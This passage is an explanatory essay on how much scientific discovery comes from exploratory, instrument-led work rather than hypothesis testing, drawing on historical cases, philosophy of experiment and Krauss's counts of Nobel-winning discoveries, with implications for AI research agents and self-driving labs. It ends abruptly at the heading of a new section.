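# How much scientific discovery comes from exploring with new instruments, and can automated research do it?

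## What counts as exploration, hypothesis testing and instrument-led discovery

Exploratory research means observing or experimenting to find out what is there, without setting out to test a stated hypothesis. In hypothesis-driven research, scientists state an explanation or prediction in advance and design the work to test it. Krauss (2024) points out in *Redefining the scientific method* that textbooks and dictionaries usually present hypothesis testing as part of a single "scientific method". Astronomers in particular have often worked differently. In *Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data*, Norris (2016) gives the example of the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram, which plots observations of stars. It began as a way of arranging data, and theories of how stars evolve came later.

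Companies and universities are now building AI systems to do research, so how much discovery comes from exploration has become a practical question. A system that only tests hypotheses on existing data could do most of the work of science if most discoveries come from such tests, but only part of it if a large share come from looking at nature with new instruments. Forecasts of how fast AI will speed up science therefore depend partly on the size of that share, which depends heavily on what people count as exploration.

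### Three questions about a discovery

Discussions of exploration often run together three yes-or-no questions:

- Were the researchers testing a hypothesis?
- Did they expect the result?
- Was the instrument or method new to the problem?

Krauss classified several hundred major discoveries, using the main publication of each to decide whether it tested a hypothesis. A study counted as testing a hypothesis if it formulated and assessed a proposed explanation, but not if it was exploratory.

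Serendipity means finding something valuable without looking for it. It can happen during exploration or during a carefully planned test.

A discovery is instrument-led if it became possible because somebody applied a new instrument or method to the problem for the first time, whether or not they were testing a hypothesis. This definition is much narrower than one that includes every discovery in which researchers used an instrument. Krauss counts any complex tool that extends the senses or the mind, including statistical methods and centrifuges, and does not require the tool to be new. Almost every modern discovery involves an instrument by that standard, so we can learn little from it about how many became possible only because of a new one.

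Norris describes what a new instrument adds in terms of observational parameter space, the range of things an instrument can vary or resolve: wavelength, sensitivity, polarisation, the size of the features it can pick out and how quickly it can register a change. Astronomers have covered some regions of this space thoroughly and have never observed others. Norris sorts astronomical discoveries into those that came from testing a hypothesis and unexpected ones that came from observing a new region. The second group combines the absence of a hypothesis, surprise and a new instrument. Norris acknowledges that these do not always occur together, and cites pulsars, which were found unexpectedly in a study with another purpose.

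Four well-known cases show how far apart the answers can be.

| Case | Were the researchers testing a hypothesis? | Did they expect the result? | Was the instrument or method new to the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays (1895) | No | No | No |
| Higgs boson (2012) | Yes | Yes, apart from the exact mass | Yes |
| Human genome sequence (2003) | No | The sequence, yes; the low number of genes, no | Yes, as an upgrade of an existing technique |
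| Special relativity (1905) | No, not against new data | Only in part | No |

**X-rays.** Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was interested in cathode rays, which stream from the negative electrode when a current passes through an evacuated glass tube. The Röntgen Museum's *Roentgen's lab* quotes his recollection from 1896 that he had resolved to do some experiments of his own when he had time, and had not been working long when he "observed something new". He had wrapped a tube in black paper in a dark room, and a paper screen coated with barium platinocyanide glowed when he brought it near. The glow was still visible two metres away. In *On a New Kind of Rays*, Röntgen describes the experiments that followed, in which he mostly put objects between the tube and the screen, including a book of a thousand pages, blocks of wood, sheets of various metals and his hand. He offers an explanation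 only at the end, suggesting that the rays might be longitudinal waves in the ether, and admits that the idea needs a firmer foundation. The explanation was wrong, but the discovery did not depend on it.

The equipment was not new. Physicists had been studying electrical discharges in evacuated tubes since the 1850s, according to a history from the International Union of Crystallography. A reporter for McClure's Magazine who visited the laboratory in 1896 found it bare, with an ordinary induction coil and a Crookes tube. Busch (2023), in *Claims of priority*, adds that earlier researchers had produced X-rays, and even taken X-ray images, without knowing it. The discovery came when somebody noticed the effect and followed it up, so X-rays are a clear case of exploration but a poor example of instrument-led discovery, although people often cite them when they argue for new instruments.

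Whether a discovery involved hypothesis testing also depends on where the episode begins and ends. Röntgen's study was exploratory, but once he had seen the glow, he tested specific hypotheses about it. Cathode rays bend in a magnetic field, so he tried strong magnets on the new rays, saw no deflection, and concluded that they were not cathode rays.

**The Higgs boson.** Physicists had predicted this particle decades earlier as part of the mechanism that gives other elementary particles their mass. It was the last unobserved elementary particle in the Standard Model, the prevailing theory of particle physics. *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2012) reports a search for it among proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's accelerator near Geneva. The team tuned several of its analyses on simulated data and froze them before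 looking at the 2012 collisions. In one decay channel, it also didn't look at the region of interest until control samples matched the predictions. Precautions like these make sense only when researchers have something to test, because they guard against adjusting the test until it gives the answer the researchers hope for.

The collaboration found a particle with a mass of about 126 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The probability that a chance fluctuation of the background would produce so strong a signal was 1.7 in a billion. The theory had not fixed the mass, so the physicists had to search a range of values, but earlier experiments had ruled out most of that range. The new machine also mattered, because teams at the Tevatron, an older American collider, had seen a broad excess of events in the same region at a combined strength of only 2.8 standard deviations,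 compared with the 5.9 that ATLAS reached. Norris lists the Higgs boson as a success of hypothesis testing, and it is equally an instrument-led discovery.

**The human genome.** The Human Genome Project set out to read all three billion base pairs, the chemical letters of human DNA. Green, Watson and Collins, who had all directed the American institute that helped launch it, write in *Twenty-five years of big biology* (2015) that the project "ran against the grain of hypothesis-driven research". It aimed to produce basic information that later investigators could use. Hood and Rowen, in *The Human Genome Project* (2013), call the result a "parts list". Biologists also call this way of working "discovery science", a term that Thomas, in *Beyond Serendipity*, attributes to Hood. It means large-scale, technology-driven observation that need not test a particular hypothesis, though it may suggest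 some.

The Human Genome Project was planned to produce the sequence, so obtaining it surprised nobody, but the number of genes was a surprise. *Gene Sweepstakes (GeneSweep)*, by Ledbetter and Utz, recounts that when the project began in 1990, the prevailing view was that humans had more than 100,000 genes. From 2000 to 2003, more than 460 people bet on the number, some guessing above 200,000. The winning entry was 25,947, and later studies have lowered the estimate to about 20,000. One reason for the high guesses was that the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has well under a few thousand cells, had about 20,000 genes, and most people assumed that a human must need more. A project designed to explore can therefore deliver exactly what its planners promised and still produce a large surprise.

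Whether the instruments were new is a matter of judgement, and careful people who agree on the facts could classify this case differently. The project's leaders knew in 1990 that they would have to develop much of the technology during the project. Green and colleagues describe the sequencing machines it ended up using as revolutionary, the product of many small improvements. Hood and Rowen describe the same machines as a highly parallel version of first-generation technology, with 96 capillaries running side by side, and note that the hoped-for replacement did not arrive in time.

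**Special relativity.** Einstein (1905) begins *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* by pointing out that moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet, yet the theory of the day explained the two cases differently. He conjectured that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and adopted this as a postulate. He also postulated that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. From these he derived several consequences, including that a moving clock runs slow. He reported no new measurements and had no new apparatus.

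The result was only partly what Einstein had been looking for. *Einstein for Everyone*, by the historian Norton, describes seven or more years of work in which Einstein wanted to keep the principle of relativity and at first tried, unsuccessfully, to do so by letting the speed of light vary with its source. He succeeded by giving up the idea that two events are simultaneous for everybody, which by his later account came to him suddenly after a long talk with his friend Michele Besso. The entry in the table is "no" because he did not test the theory against new data, though one could say he had been testing hypotheses all along, on paper and against results already known.

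A "no" to the hypothesis question does not mean that the work was exploratory, because it may have been theoretical. Einstein's work on relativity, for example, involved neither observing nor experimenting. Krauss's examples of Nobel-winning work that did not directly test a hypothesis include two theories, Niels Jerne's account of how antibodies form and James Peebles's framework for cosmology. Estimating the exploratory share therefore requires first removing theory from the "no hypothesis" group.

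Norton also notes that Einstein's 1905 paper does not follow the steps by which he reached its argument. This matters for any classification based on published papers. A finished paper is usually the best evidence available, but it shows how scientists justified a result, and they may have found it quite differently.

### A share of what?

Even if everyone agreed on how to classify each case, "the share of discovery that comes from exploration" could mean the share of discoveries, counting each equally, or the share weighted by importance, if prizes, citations or something else can measure it. It could also mean the share of scientists' time and money that is spent on exploration.

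Exploration's share of a field can differ a great deal depending on whether we count projects, spending, discoveries or citations. In a hypothetical field of 100 projects, 90 test hypotheses and cost $1 million each, while 10 explore with new instruments and cost $9 million each. The tests produce 12 discoveries with 100 citations each, and the explorations produce 4 with 600 citations each. Exploration then accounts for 10% of the projects, half the spending, a quarter of the discoveries and two-thirds of the citations.

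| Measure, in the imaginary field | Hypothesis-driven | Exploratory | Exploratory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Money | $90 million | $90 million | 50% |
| Discoveries | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| Citations to the discoveries | 1,200 | 2,400 | 67% |

All four percentages are correct, so a writer could choose whichever one best supports their case. Real discoveries are just as unequal in the effort they took. The human genome and special relativity might each take up one line on a list of great discoveries, but the genome project cost roughly $3 billion and involved more than 2,000 researchers, while relativity came from one man's thinking over several years.

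Norris claims that most major discoveries in astronomy were unplanned, but also that hypothesis testing probably drives most scientific progress. Both can be true if major discoveries are rare and most progress consists of smaller, planned steps.

These shares do not measure how often projects succeed. In the imaginary field, an exploratory project has a 40% chance of producing a discovery and a hypothesis test has about a 13% chance, but the tests produce three times as many discoveries per dollar. A list of famous discoveries is not enough to calculate such rates, because it leaves out the projects that found nothing. For each figure, the following sections state what the researchers counted, who classified it and what source they used.

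### The AI systems in question

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that plans and carries out many steps of a research task with little human direction. It may search the literature, propose ideas, write and run code, analyse the results and draft a paper, without operating a physical instrument. A self-driving laboratory is a robotic laboratory in which software chooses each experiment based on the results of earlier ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a cycle in which the software selects an experiment and translates it into instructions, the robots carry it out, and the software analyses the data, updates its model and selects the next experiment. By this definition, a robot that works through a list of experiments written in advance is ordinary automation.

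Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, to compare automated research systems. An agent might have to reproduce a known result or raise a program's score on some measure. Exploration is often open-ended, meaning that it has no single known answer or score to aim at, so it is hard to grade.

In late 2026, agents can take a computational project from idea to finished manuscript, and can propose and interpret laboratory experiments. But King judges that no system yet matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist. King also observes that people still largely choose a system's instruments, materials and goals in advance, and that systems rarely invent new experimental techniques.

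Many self-driving laboratories optimise rather than test explanations or explore in the sense used here. People choose a quantity, such as the yield of a chemical reaction, and the software looks for the conditions that raise it. This can be very useful, and the best conditions may surprise everybody, but the software works from the measurements that its designers chose to collect. If Röntgen's laboratory had been robotic and had recorded only the current through the tube, its data would not have shown that a screen was glowing two metres away.

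## What historians and philosophers have found in case studies

Historians and philosophers of science have long debated whether new ideas or new tools do more to change science. Most of their evidence comes from case studies, each of which reconstructs a single episode from papers, notebooks and instruments.

### Concepts and tools

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn emphasised the role of ideas. Rees (2012), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions at Fifty*, summarises his view as being that what scientists discover depends largely on the questions they ask, and that these depend partly on their philosophical commitments. In Kuhn's proposed sequence, as *Ian Hacking introduces Thomas Kuhn fifty years on* (2012) sets it out, scientists first solve puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm. Serious anomalies then lead to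 a crisis, which ends when a new paradigm replaces the old one.

New instruments play little part in this account. Allan Franklin points out in *Experimental Questions* that even Kuhn's history of early quantum theory hardly mentions the experiments on black-body radiation, the glow of hot objects that the theory had to explain. Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), by contrast, is a history of the machines of particle physics. *The Culture of Exploratory Experimentation at CERN and the Future Colliders* (Panoutsopoulos, 2019) describes how Galison divides physics into three connected but partly independent levels: theory, experiment and instruments. Each level has its own turning points, so experimenters can make progress while theorists are stuck.

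The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that new tools have driven more scientific revolutions than new concepts have. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997) he counted seven major concept-driven revolutions in 500 years: quantum mechanics, and six that he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions, roughly three-quarters of the total. His two main examples were Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to work out the structure of large biological molecules.

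This is one physicist's rough tally. Dyson gave no rule with it for what counts as a revolution or for deciding what drove one, and other people's lists differ. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar, in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, agrees with Dyson that tools are important, but names four concept-driven revolutions in chemistry alone, including the periodic table, and counts thermodynamics as another in physics. One of the four, the application of quantum mechanics to chemical bonds, arguably belongs to a revolution already on Dyson's list. Adding the other three and thermodynamics would bring the concept-driven total to eleven and cut the share of tools from 74% to 65%.

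Dyson's tally also doesn't show whether anybody was testing a hypothesis. Watson and Crick needed X-ray measurements to discover the structure of DNA, but they used them to check structures they had proposed, not simply to see what was there. In a 2012 passage that *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes, Dyson wrote that the concept-driven and tool-driven pictures of science were both true but incomplete, because science needs new concepts and new tools. If most revolutions need both, assigning each one to a single cause is partly subjective.

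### How an exploratory experiment works

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiments often come before any theory of what they reveal. One of his examples is the astronomer William Herschel, who noticed in 1800 that the coloured filters he used to look at the Sun let through different amounts of heat. Herschel investigated this with thermometers and prisms, and changed his mind as he worked about whether heat and light were the same thing.

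The historian Friedrich Steinle named and systematically described "exploratory experimentation". His *Entering New Fields* (1997) uses the term for experiments not driven by a specific theory, typically done when scientists lack a theory or even suitable concepts. *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology* (Elliott, 2007) finds four main features in Steinle's cases. Experimenters systematically vary the conditions, look for regularities (often of the form "if this, then that"), frequently need new concepts to state those regularities, and try to reduce the apparatus to the conditions necessary for the effect.

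Steinle added in a 2002 paper that the apparatus must allow many variations and remain open to unexpected outcomes. By contrast, he wrote, instruments for testing a prediction are "specifically designed for a single effect" (quoted in Karaca 2016, *A case study in experimental exploration*).

This definition covers only part of exploratory research. It would exclude the Human Genome Project, because biologists already had a well-developed theory of what DNA is and does. Steinle contrasts exploratory experimentation with theory-driven experimentation, which includes more than hypothesis testing, such as measuring a quantity that an accepted theory has defined.

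André-Marie Ampère's work on electricity, one of Steinle's main cases, began with someone else's unexpected finding. According to a history from IEEE, the engineering society, the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted used a powerful battery in July 1820 to confirm that a current deflects a magnetic needle. Ørsted explained that well-known physicists had missed the effect a few years earlier because they had left the circuit open. The news reached the Academy of Sciences in Paris on 4 September, when Ampère was present.

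Ampère had no established theory to explain why a current turns a magnet. He used an "astatic" needle, mounted so that the Earth's magnetism could not turn it, which left the wire as the main influence. He then varied the strength and polarity of the battery and the length and material of the needle. He varied the needle's position most extensively, moving it above, below, and to the left and right of the wire, horizontally and vertically. According to Steinle, he wanted to find out which of these factors contributed to the deflection and to express the result as a rule.

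The rule needed a new way to describe direction, because a bare wire has no left or right side. Ampère imagined a person lying along the wire and facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head. The needle's north pole always turns towards that person's left. Anyone can use this rule without knowing what electricity is.

Ampère also had to work out what was flowing, and where. His battery was a Volta pile, a stack of zinc and silver discs separated by wet paperboard (Blondel and Benseghir, 2017). He placed one compass above the pile and another above the connecting wire. Blondel and Benseghir argue that this experiment supported a new concept, an electric current that is the same in the pile and the wire and has only a direction and an intensity. Physicists had been using Volta's pile for two decades without that concept.

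The work soon became more theoretical. Ampère showed that two wires carrying currents attract or repel each other depending on the directions of the currents, and he set out to find the force between two tiny pieces of wire. Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, gives the law he eventually reached:

force = i i′ ds ds′ (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β) / r²

Here i and i′ are the currents, ds and ds′ are the lengths of the two pieces, and r is the distance between them. The angles α and β lie between each piece and the line joining them, and γ is the angle between the plane containing that line and one piece and the plane containing that line and the other. For two pieces side by side with currents in the same direction, α and β are 90° and γ is zero, so the bracket equals 1 and they attract. For two pieces end to end, α and β are zero, so the bracket equals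 −½ and they repel half as strongly.

By 1826 Ampère was testing predictions. Hofmann relates that Ampère burst into tears that year after a test of his theory of magnetism contradicted his prediction, though a revised version succeeded. His research therefore included both exploration and tests, as Röntgen's work on X-rays did.

It is also hard to say how much of Ampère's success came from exploring. Hofmann lists exploratory experiments among several factors, including Ampère's philosophical views and his position outside the dominant school of French physics, and argues that timing mattered too. In 1814 Ampère was in personal turmoil and busy writing mathematics papers to win election to the national academy, so he could hardly have taken up a discovery like Ørsted's. Exploration also led different people to different theories. Steinle's later book compares Ampère with Michael Faraday,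 who started from the same discovery and also experimented in an exploratory way. Faraday's work led to the idea of fields filling space, which was incompatible with Ampère's forces acting at a distance.

### From one measurement to thousands

Scientists kept exploring even after their fields had theories. The philosopher Richard Burian described one case, Jean Brachet's work on DNA and RNA between 1938 and 1952. Brachet's group wanted to find out where in the cell these substances were and when they appeared. Karaca recounts that the group could locate both without relying on a hypothesis about what either one did. They checked the results of several techniques against one another, because a stain that coloured the wrong substance would have misled them.

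Newer instruments have made this kind of survey much easier. Laura Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, compares two studies of how yeast cells control their genes as they prepare to divide. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford and colleagues studied why levels of histones, the proteins around which DNA winds, change during the cell division cycle. The cells might be varying the amount of histone messenger RNA, which carries the genes' instructions, or translating a constant amount at varying rates. The team took samples every few minutes and measured the messenger RNA with a Northern blot, a technique that detects one kind at a time. The amount changed dramatically, which favoured the first explanation. Over two decades, biologists using such methods identified about 100 genes whose activity follows the cycle.

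In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues instead used DNA microarrays, glass slides with spots of DNA from every yeast gene, to measure nearly all of the cell's messenger RNA at once. They were not testing a hypothesis about any particular gene. From about 400,000 measurements, they identified about 800 genes whose messenger RNA levels varied significantly over the cell cycle. Making that many measurements at one Northern blot a day would have taken roughly 1,100 years.

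Hereford's group had believed that only a small number of genes behaved this way, which gave them good reason to study histones but little reason to check thousands of other genes. The totals are not quite comparable, because biologists had also worked out how the first 100 genes were regulated, while Spellman's team mainly produced a catalogue and put the data online for others to analyse.

Franklin attributes the change of method to efficiency. A hypothesis is useful when each measurement takes a day, because most unguided guesses waste that day. Scientists can reasonably look without one when a single experiment covers every gene, but they still need some idea of what is worth measuring. Franklin repeats a story about the physicist George Darwin, who reportedly recommended an occasional crazy experiment, such as playing the trumpet to tulips every morning. Spellman's team had a much better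 chance of finding something, because biologists already knew that messenger RNA affects what cells do. Franklin argues this informally and does not compare success rates across a sample of experiments.

### Does theory come first anyway?

Many philosophers would object that no observation is free of theory. A physicist who reads a voltmeter relies on a theory of how it works, and a biologist who looks at a microarray relies on the theory that matching strands of DNA stick together. Theory also influences what people notice and how they describe it. If all this counts as being guided by theory, no research is purely exploratory.

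The usual reply distinguishes two kinds of theory. Scientists may need one kind to build an instrument or interpret its readings, and they may also have a theory that predicts what the instrument will find. Franklin calls the first kind the "theoretical background" and the second "local theory". Spellman's team had plenty of theoretical background but no local theory. Similarly, Röntgen knew that his coated screen could glow, but he had no theory that predicted a glow two metres from a covered tube.

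Karaca (2012), in *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, makes a similar distinction in particle physics. In the late 1960s, physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center fired electrons at protons and neutrons and systematically varied the conditions. They used Maxwell's electrodynamics and quantum field theory throughout, but had no established theory of what was inside the protons and neutrons. The experiments led to the discovery of quarks. The distinction works well here because the experiments relied heavily on theory that left their main question open.

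### Exploration at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider is a harder test of the value of exploring with new instruments, because its most famous discovery, the Higgs boson, was predicted. Its planners wanted to do more than confirm the Standard Model. Panoutsopoulos, who uses the history to defend building a larger successor, quotes the report of a 1984 planning workshop. Theorists agreed that new phenomena would turn up at higher energies, but "there is no consensus on what flowers exist there". Viktor Weisskopf, a former head of CERN, had earlier compared accelerator builders to the shipbuilders and captains of Columbus's time, experimenters to the men who jumped ashore on the new islands, and theorists to those who stayed in Madrid and told Columbus he would land in India. But when Panoutsopoulos wrote in 2019, no experiment had confirmed any of the theories physicists had developed to go beyond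 the Standard Model.

Theory also affects which data experimenters keep. Karaca describes how the ATLAS experiment selected its data in the collider's first years. About 40 million collision events occurred each second, too many to record them all. Fast electronics reduced this to about 100,000 a second, and software then cut it to 2,000 and finally to 200. ATLAS therefore kept about five events per million and permanently discarded the rest. One rule was to keep events with at least one isolated electron carrying 25 GeV or more of energy at right angles to the beam. The physicists chose such rules largely because the Higgs boson and various hypothetical particles would leave traces of this kind.

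Karaca nevertheless considers the selection exploratory. The team used a wide variety of rules and also kept a sample of the very common low-energy events, in case they contained something unexpected. In Karaca's view, a procedure is exploratory if it widens the range of results an experiment could produce, even if theory guided its design. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, reply that this criterion is too broad, because running the collider for longer or slowing the wear on a detector part also widens the range of possible results.

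They look at the researchers' aims instead, and compare two ways of searching for new particles. In one, physicists choose the data that would best reveal a particle predicted by a specific theory. In the other, a model-independent search, physicists scan for any excess over what the Standard Model predicts, and choose where to look mainly by how well the detector performs there. Physicists put more weight on avoiding a false discovery in the first kind of search, and on not missing a real one in the second.

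Even in a model-independent search, physicists use theories about new particles to decide which kinds of event to scan. They also plan the search to cover gaps left by targeted searches, and report what the results imply for particular theories. Scanning fewer places reduces the chance of a false alarm. A random fluctuation of at least three standard deviations above the expected level has about a 1 in 740 chance of appearing in any one place, but about a 13% chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent places. In late 2015, for example, ATLAS and its sister experiment CMS both saw a small excess of photon pairs at about 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but it disappeared in 2016 when the teams had more data.

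At CERN, background theory is not clearly separate from a theory of the result, because ideas about possible new particles influence both which data physicists choose and which searches they run. Physicists can still look for an excess without predicting what it will be. But Beauchemin and Staley note that searches with and without such a prediction share nearly all their procedures, including the statistical tools. To classify such a study, a reader has to know what the researchers were trying to find, which the description of their methods may not reveal.

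### Machine learning on raw data

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, conclude that people can build machine learning models, which learn patterns from data, fairly independently of the theories in a field, but depend on those theories when they use the models and interpret the results. Some writers have claimed that machine learning can do science without theory, and they are partly right about how the programs learn. In a common form of training, software adjusts a model to reduce the average value of (y − m(x))², where x is a set of measurements, y is the correct answer and m(x) is the model's prediction, and nothing in that formula refers to physics or biology.

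The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch makes a related distinction, which Termine and colleagues discuss. Machine learning does not need assumptions about how the measured quantities depend on one another, but somebody must first choose quantities relevant to the question. A program that searched Spellman's 400,000 measurements might find a pattern no biologist had suspected, but it could not find a change in a protein that left the messenger RNA unaffected, because the microarrays did not measure proteins.

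### Why the cases do not give a share

Together, these histories are strong evidence that scientists sometimes make important discoveries without a theory that predicts the result, and they describe in detail how. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the scholars chose the cases for what they could illustrate. Steinle picked early electricity, a field with little reliable theory. Elliott chose research on the toxicity of tiny particles because it was rich in exploratory work, and found at least four varieties of it. Karaca warns against generalising from such case studies. The same warning applies to Kuhn, who, according to Dyson, based his general model of scientific revolutions on quantum mechanics.

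Most of these histories, like lists of famous discoveries, also leave out failures. To estimate the share better, researchers need to choose the discoveries by a fixed rule before looking at how people made them. Krauss did this with prize-winning and highly cited work, and the astronomer Martin Harwit did it with cosmic phenomena.

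## Counts of prize-winning and highly cited discoveries

Krauss classified a fixed list of 761 discoveries, in effect chosen by prize committees and the writers of seven books. The list consists of all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from the books, each of which lists 100 of the greatest scientists or discoveries across all fields and periods. Krauss calls the books textbooks, though titles such as *100 Scientists Who Shaped World History* suggest that some are popular reference works.

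Krauss checked each discovery's main publication for hypothesis testing, a description of collecting observational data, and an experiment. For a Nobel Prize, the main publication is the prize-winning paper.

| What the study did | All 761 discoveries | Discoveries since 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Used observation | 94% | 94% |
| Tested a hypothesis | 81% | 83% |
| Used experiment | 75% | 77% |
| Did all three | 71% | 75% |

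Krauss uses these figures to argue that the textbook "scientific method" is not universal, because a quarter of discoveries since 1900 did not combine all three steps. Krauss also cites a study of major science institutions, including the US National Science Foundation and National Institutes of Health, which found that they mainly endorse hypothesis testing and generally do not endorse exploratory methods. But in the same figures, about four in five major discoveries came from work that tested a hypothesis, at least as the discoverers wrote it up.

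### How much of the rest was exploratory?

The 19% of discoveries that tested no hypothesis include pure theory, which is not exploration. Krauss does not report how many of them were theoretical, but 6% of all discoveries used no observation. Between 13% and 19% of discoveries, or about 100 to 145, therefore used observation without testing a hypothesis. The lower figure assumes that none of the 6% tested a hypothesis, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did. For discoveries since 1900, the same calculation gives 11% to 17%.

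The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range. Krauss's examples of discoveries without observation include Feynman diagrams, a way of drawing and calculating how particles interact, and the Nash equilibrium, a concept from the mathematics of strategy. Such work seldom involves testing a hypothesis against data.

The percentages also allow a finer breakdown, because every discovery that used experiment also used observation.

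| Type of study | Tested a hypothesis | Did not test a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| With an experiment | 71% | 4% |
| Without an experiment | 10% | 15% (9–15% observational, 0–6% theoretical) |

Only about 4% of major discoveries, or roughly 30, came from experiments that tested no hypothesis, like Ampère's first work with the magnetic needle. By this count, most of the discoveries that may have come from exploration came from observation without experiment.

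The 4% is so low partly because Krauss seems to define hypothesis testing broadly. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries as new methods or tools, such as the electron microscope. Experiments were part of 82% of all the Nobel-winning discoveries and a higher share of the new methods and tools, so at least 122 of the 149 involved experiments. But even allowing for rounding, at most 38 of the 761 discoveries in the whole list involved experiments without testing a hypothesis. If Krauss coded both studies in the same way, at least 84 of the 149 methods and tools therefore count as results of hypothesis tests.

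It is debatable whether building a better microscope counts as testing an explanation. Reclassifying those 84 would lower the share of discoveries that tested a hypothesis from 81% to about 70%. It would not raise the exploratory share, because inventing a tool is different from using one to see what is there. Some of the discoveries in the 13% to 19% range may also be inventions, so 13% is not a firm minimum for exploration.

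Fields differ widely in how often their discoveries combined observation, experiment and hypothesis testing, but this is weaker evidence about exploration than it seems. About half of the Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy and in economics and the social sciences did not combine all three, compared with a quarter in physics. When Krauss added 100 discoveries from the same period that had not won a Nobel Prize, the share that did combine them ranged from 35% to 93% across fields. Astronomers can't experiment on stars, so they would score low on this measure even if they tested a hypothesis every time. Astronomers' own records of how they made discoveries are a better guide, and they show a higher share of surprises.

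### What a published paper hides

Krauss's figures depend on how accurately the papers describe the research. In a 1963 talk, *Is the Scientific Paper a Fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that papers misrepresent how scientists think. The usual format puts the results before the discussion, as if the scientists had gathered facts with open minds and only then looked for an explanation. Medawar thought they had usually started with a hypothesis. If he was right, Krauss's 81% may be too low.

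Scientists also do the reverse. Some notice a pattern in their data and then write the paper as though they had predicted it, which psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). Others leave out an early stage when they had no clear idea. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (2026) reports that the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher trace six published papers back to confused, hypothesis-free discussions about gene expression. A reader who classified those six papers by their text might find a hypothesis in every one. To learn which distortion is more common, somebody would have to compare a sample of Krauss's papers with the notebooks and letters behind them, as historians have done for Ampère.

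Most breakthroughs were also fairly conventional in a second count, which addressed a different question. Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken (2020), as described in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?* (Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, 2026), analysed 335 articles that the journal Science had included in its annual "Breakthrough of the Year" announcements. They judged that 77% started from a known question and gave an answer in line with existing theory. Only 11% challenged the existing literature.

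This is evidence against the idea that most breakthroughs overturn what scientists believed. Some of the 77% may still be exploratory work, because a known question is not always a hypothesis. For example, "What is the sequence of the human genome?" was a well-known question for years, and the people who answered it were exploring.

### Who gets on the list

Nobel committees reward some kinds of work more than others. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, geology or ecology, and no more than three people can share a science prize, which makes large projects hard to reward. The Human Genome Project, for example, had not won a Nobel Prize by 2022, when Krauss's data end.

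The committees also choose which part of a discovery to reward. The 2013 physics prize for the Higgs mechanism went to two theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, for papers published in 1964. A list of prize-winning papers can therefore record the Higgs boson as theory and leave out the enormous experimental search that found it. The 228 discoveries taken from books fill some of these gaps, but the books' writers also chose what to celebrate.

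Both sources also favour ideas that have lasted. Krauss reports in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024) that scientists have since abandoned only 1% of more than 750 major discoveries, and none of the major methods or instruments used across fields. Krauss takes this as evidence against Kuhn's view that science advances by replacing one paradigm with another. But books about the greatest discoveries usually leave out theories that turned out to be wrong, so we would expect a low figure even if Kuhn were right.

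This selection could raise or lower the exploratory share. Committees like to see a result confirmed and explained before they reward it, which may favour research that had a theory from the start. But a spectacular surprise is easy to remember and makes a good story for a popular book.

### How many discoveries were lucky?

Krauss's *Predictable serendipity* (2026) reports "a serendipitous moment" in about one in six of the same discoveries. This is close to the 13% to 19% that used observation and tested no hypothesis, but the two groups need not be the same, as pulsars and the human genome sequence show.

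Other estimates vary widely. Campanario (1996) examined 205 "Citation Classics", short essays in which scientists recalled how their heavily cited papers came about. About 8% mentioned some kind of serendipity, half of Krauss's figure. The share may be lower because many of the most cited papers describe methods, which people usually develop on purpose. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has cited an estimate that about 25% of discoveries rely on chance, and Times Higher Education mentions observers who attribute as many as 50% to serendipity. These percentages mean little unless we know which discoveries were counted and what qualified as luck. *Serendipity in scientific research*, which introduces a series of scientists' own stories about accidental findings, says the rate is unclear but cites an estimate that it is high.

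Krauss goes further and claims that new tools explain most of this luck. Researchers using a powerful new tool for the first time often see something they were not looking for, and others with the same tool could have found it too. For example, an improved microscope revealed cells, a laboratory technique called gel diffusion led to the discovery of the hepatitis B virus, and a new spectrograph, which splits starlight into its colours, detected the first planet outside the solar system.

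Another example is X-rays, whose discovery Krauss credits to the discharge tube. This case supports only half of the argument. Others could certainly have discovered X-rays, since some had already produced them without knowing it, but the discovery came decades after physicists began using such tubes.

Krauss's explanation also needs a comparison between lucky discoveries and other major discoveries. If nearly all major discoveries relied on a new tool, finding one behind the lucky ones would not explain why they were lucky. A more convincing study would follow a set of new instruments from first use and count how many produced a surprise, what their builders expected, or nothing of note. Krauss acknowledges part of this problem in *Discovery tools*: "we only see methods that make it into publications."

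### Needing a tool and owing the discovery to it

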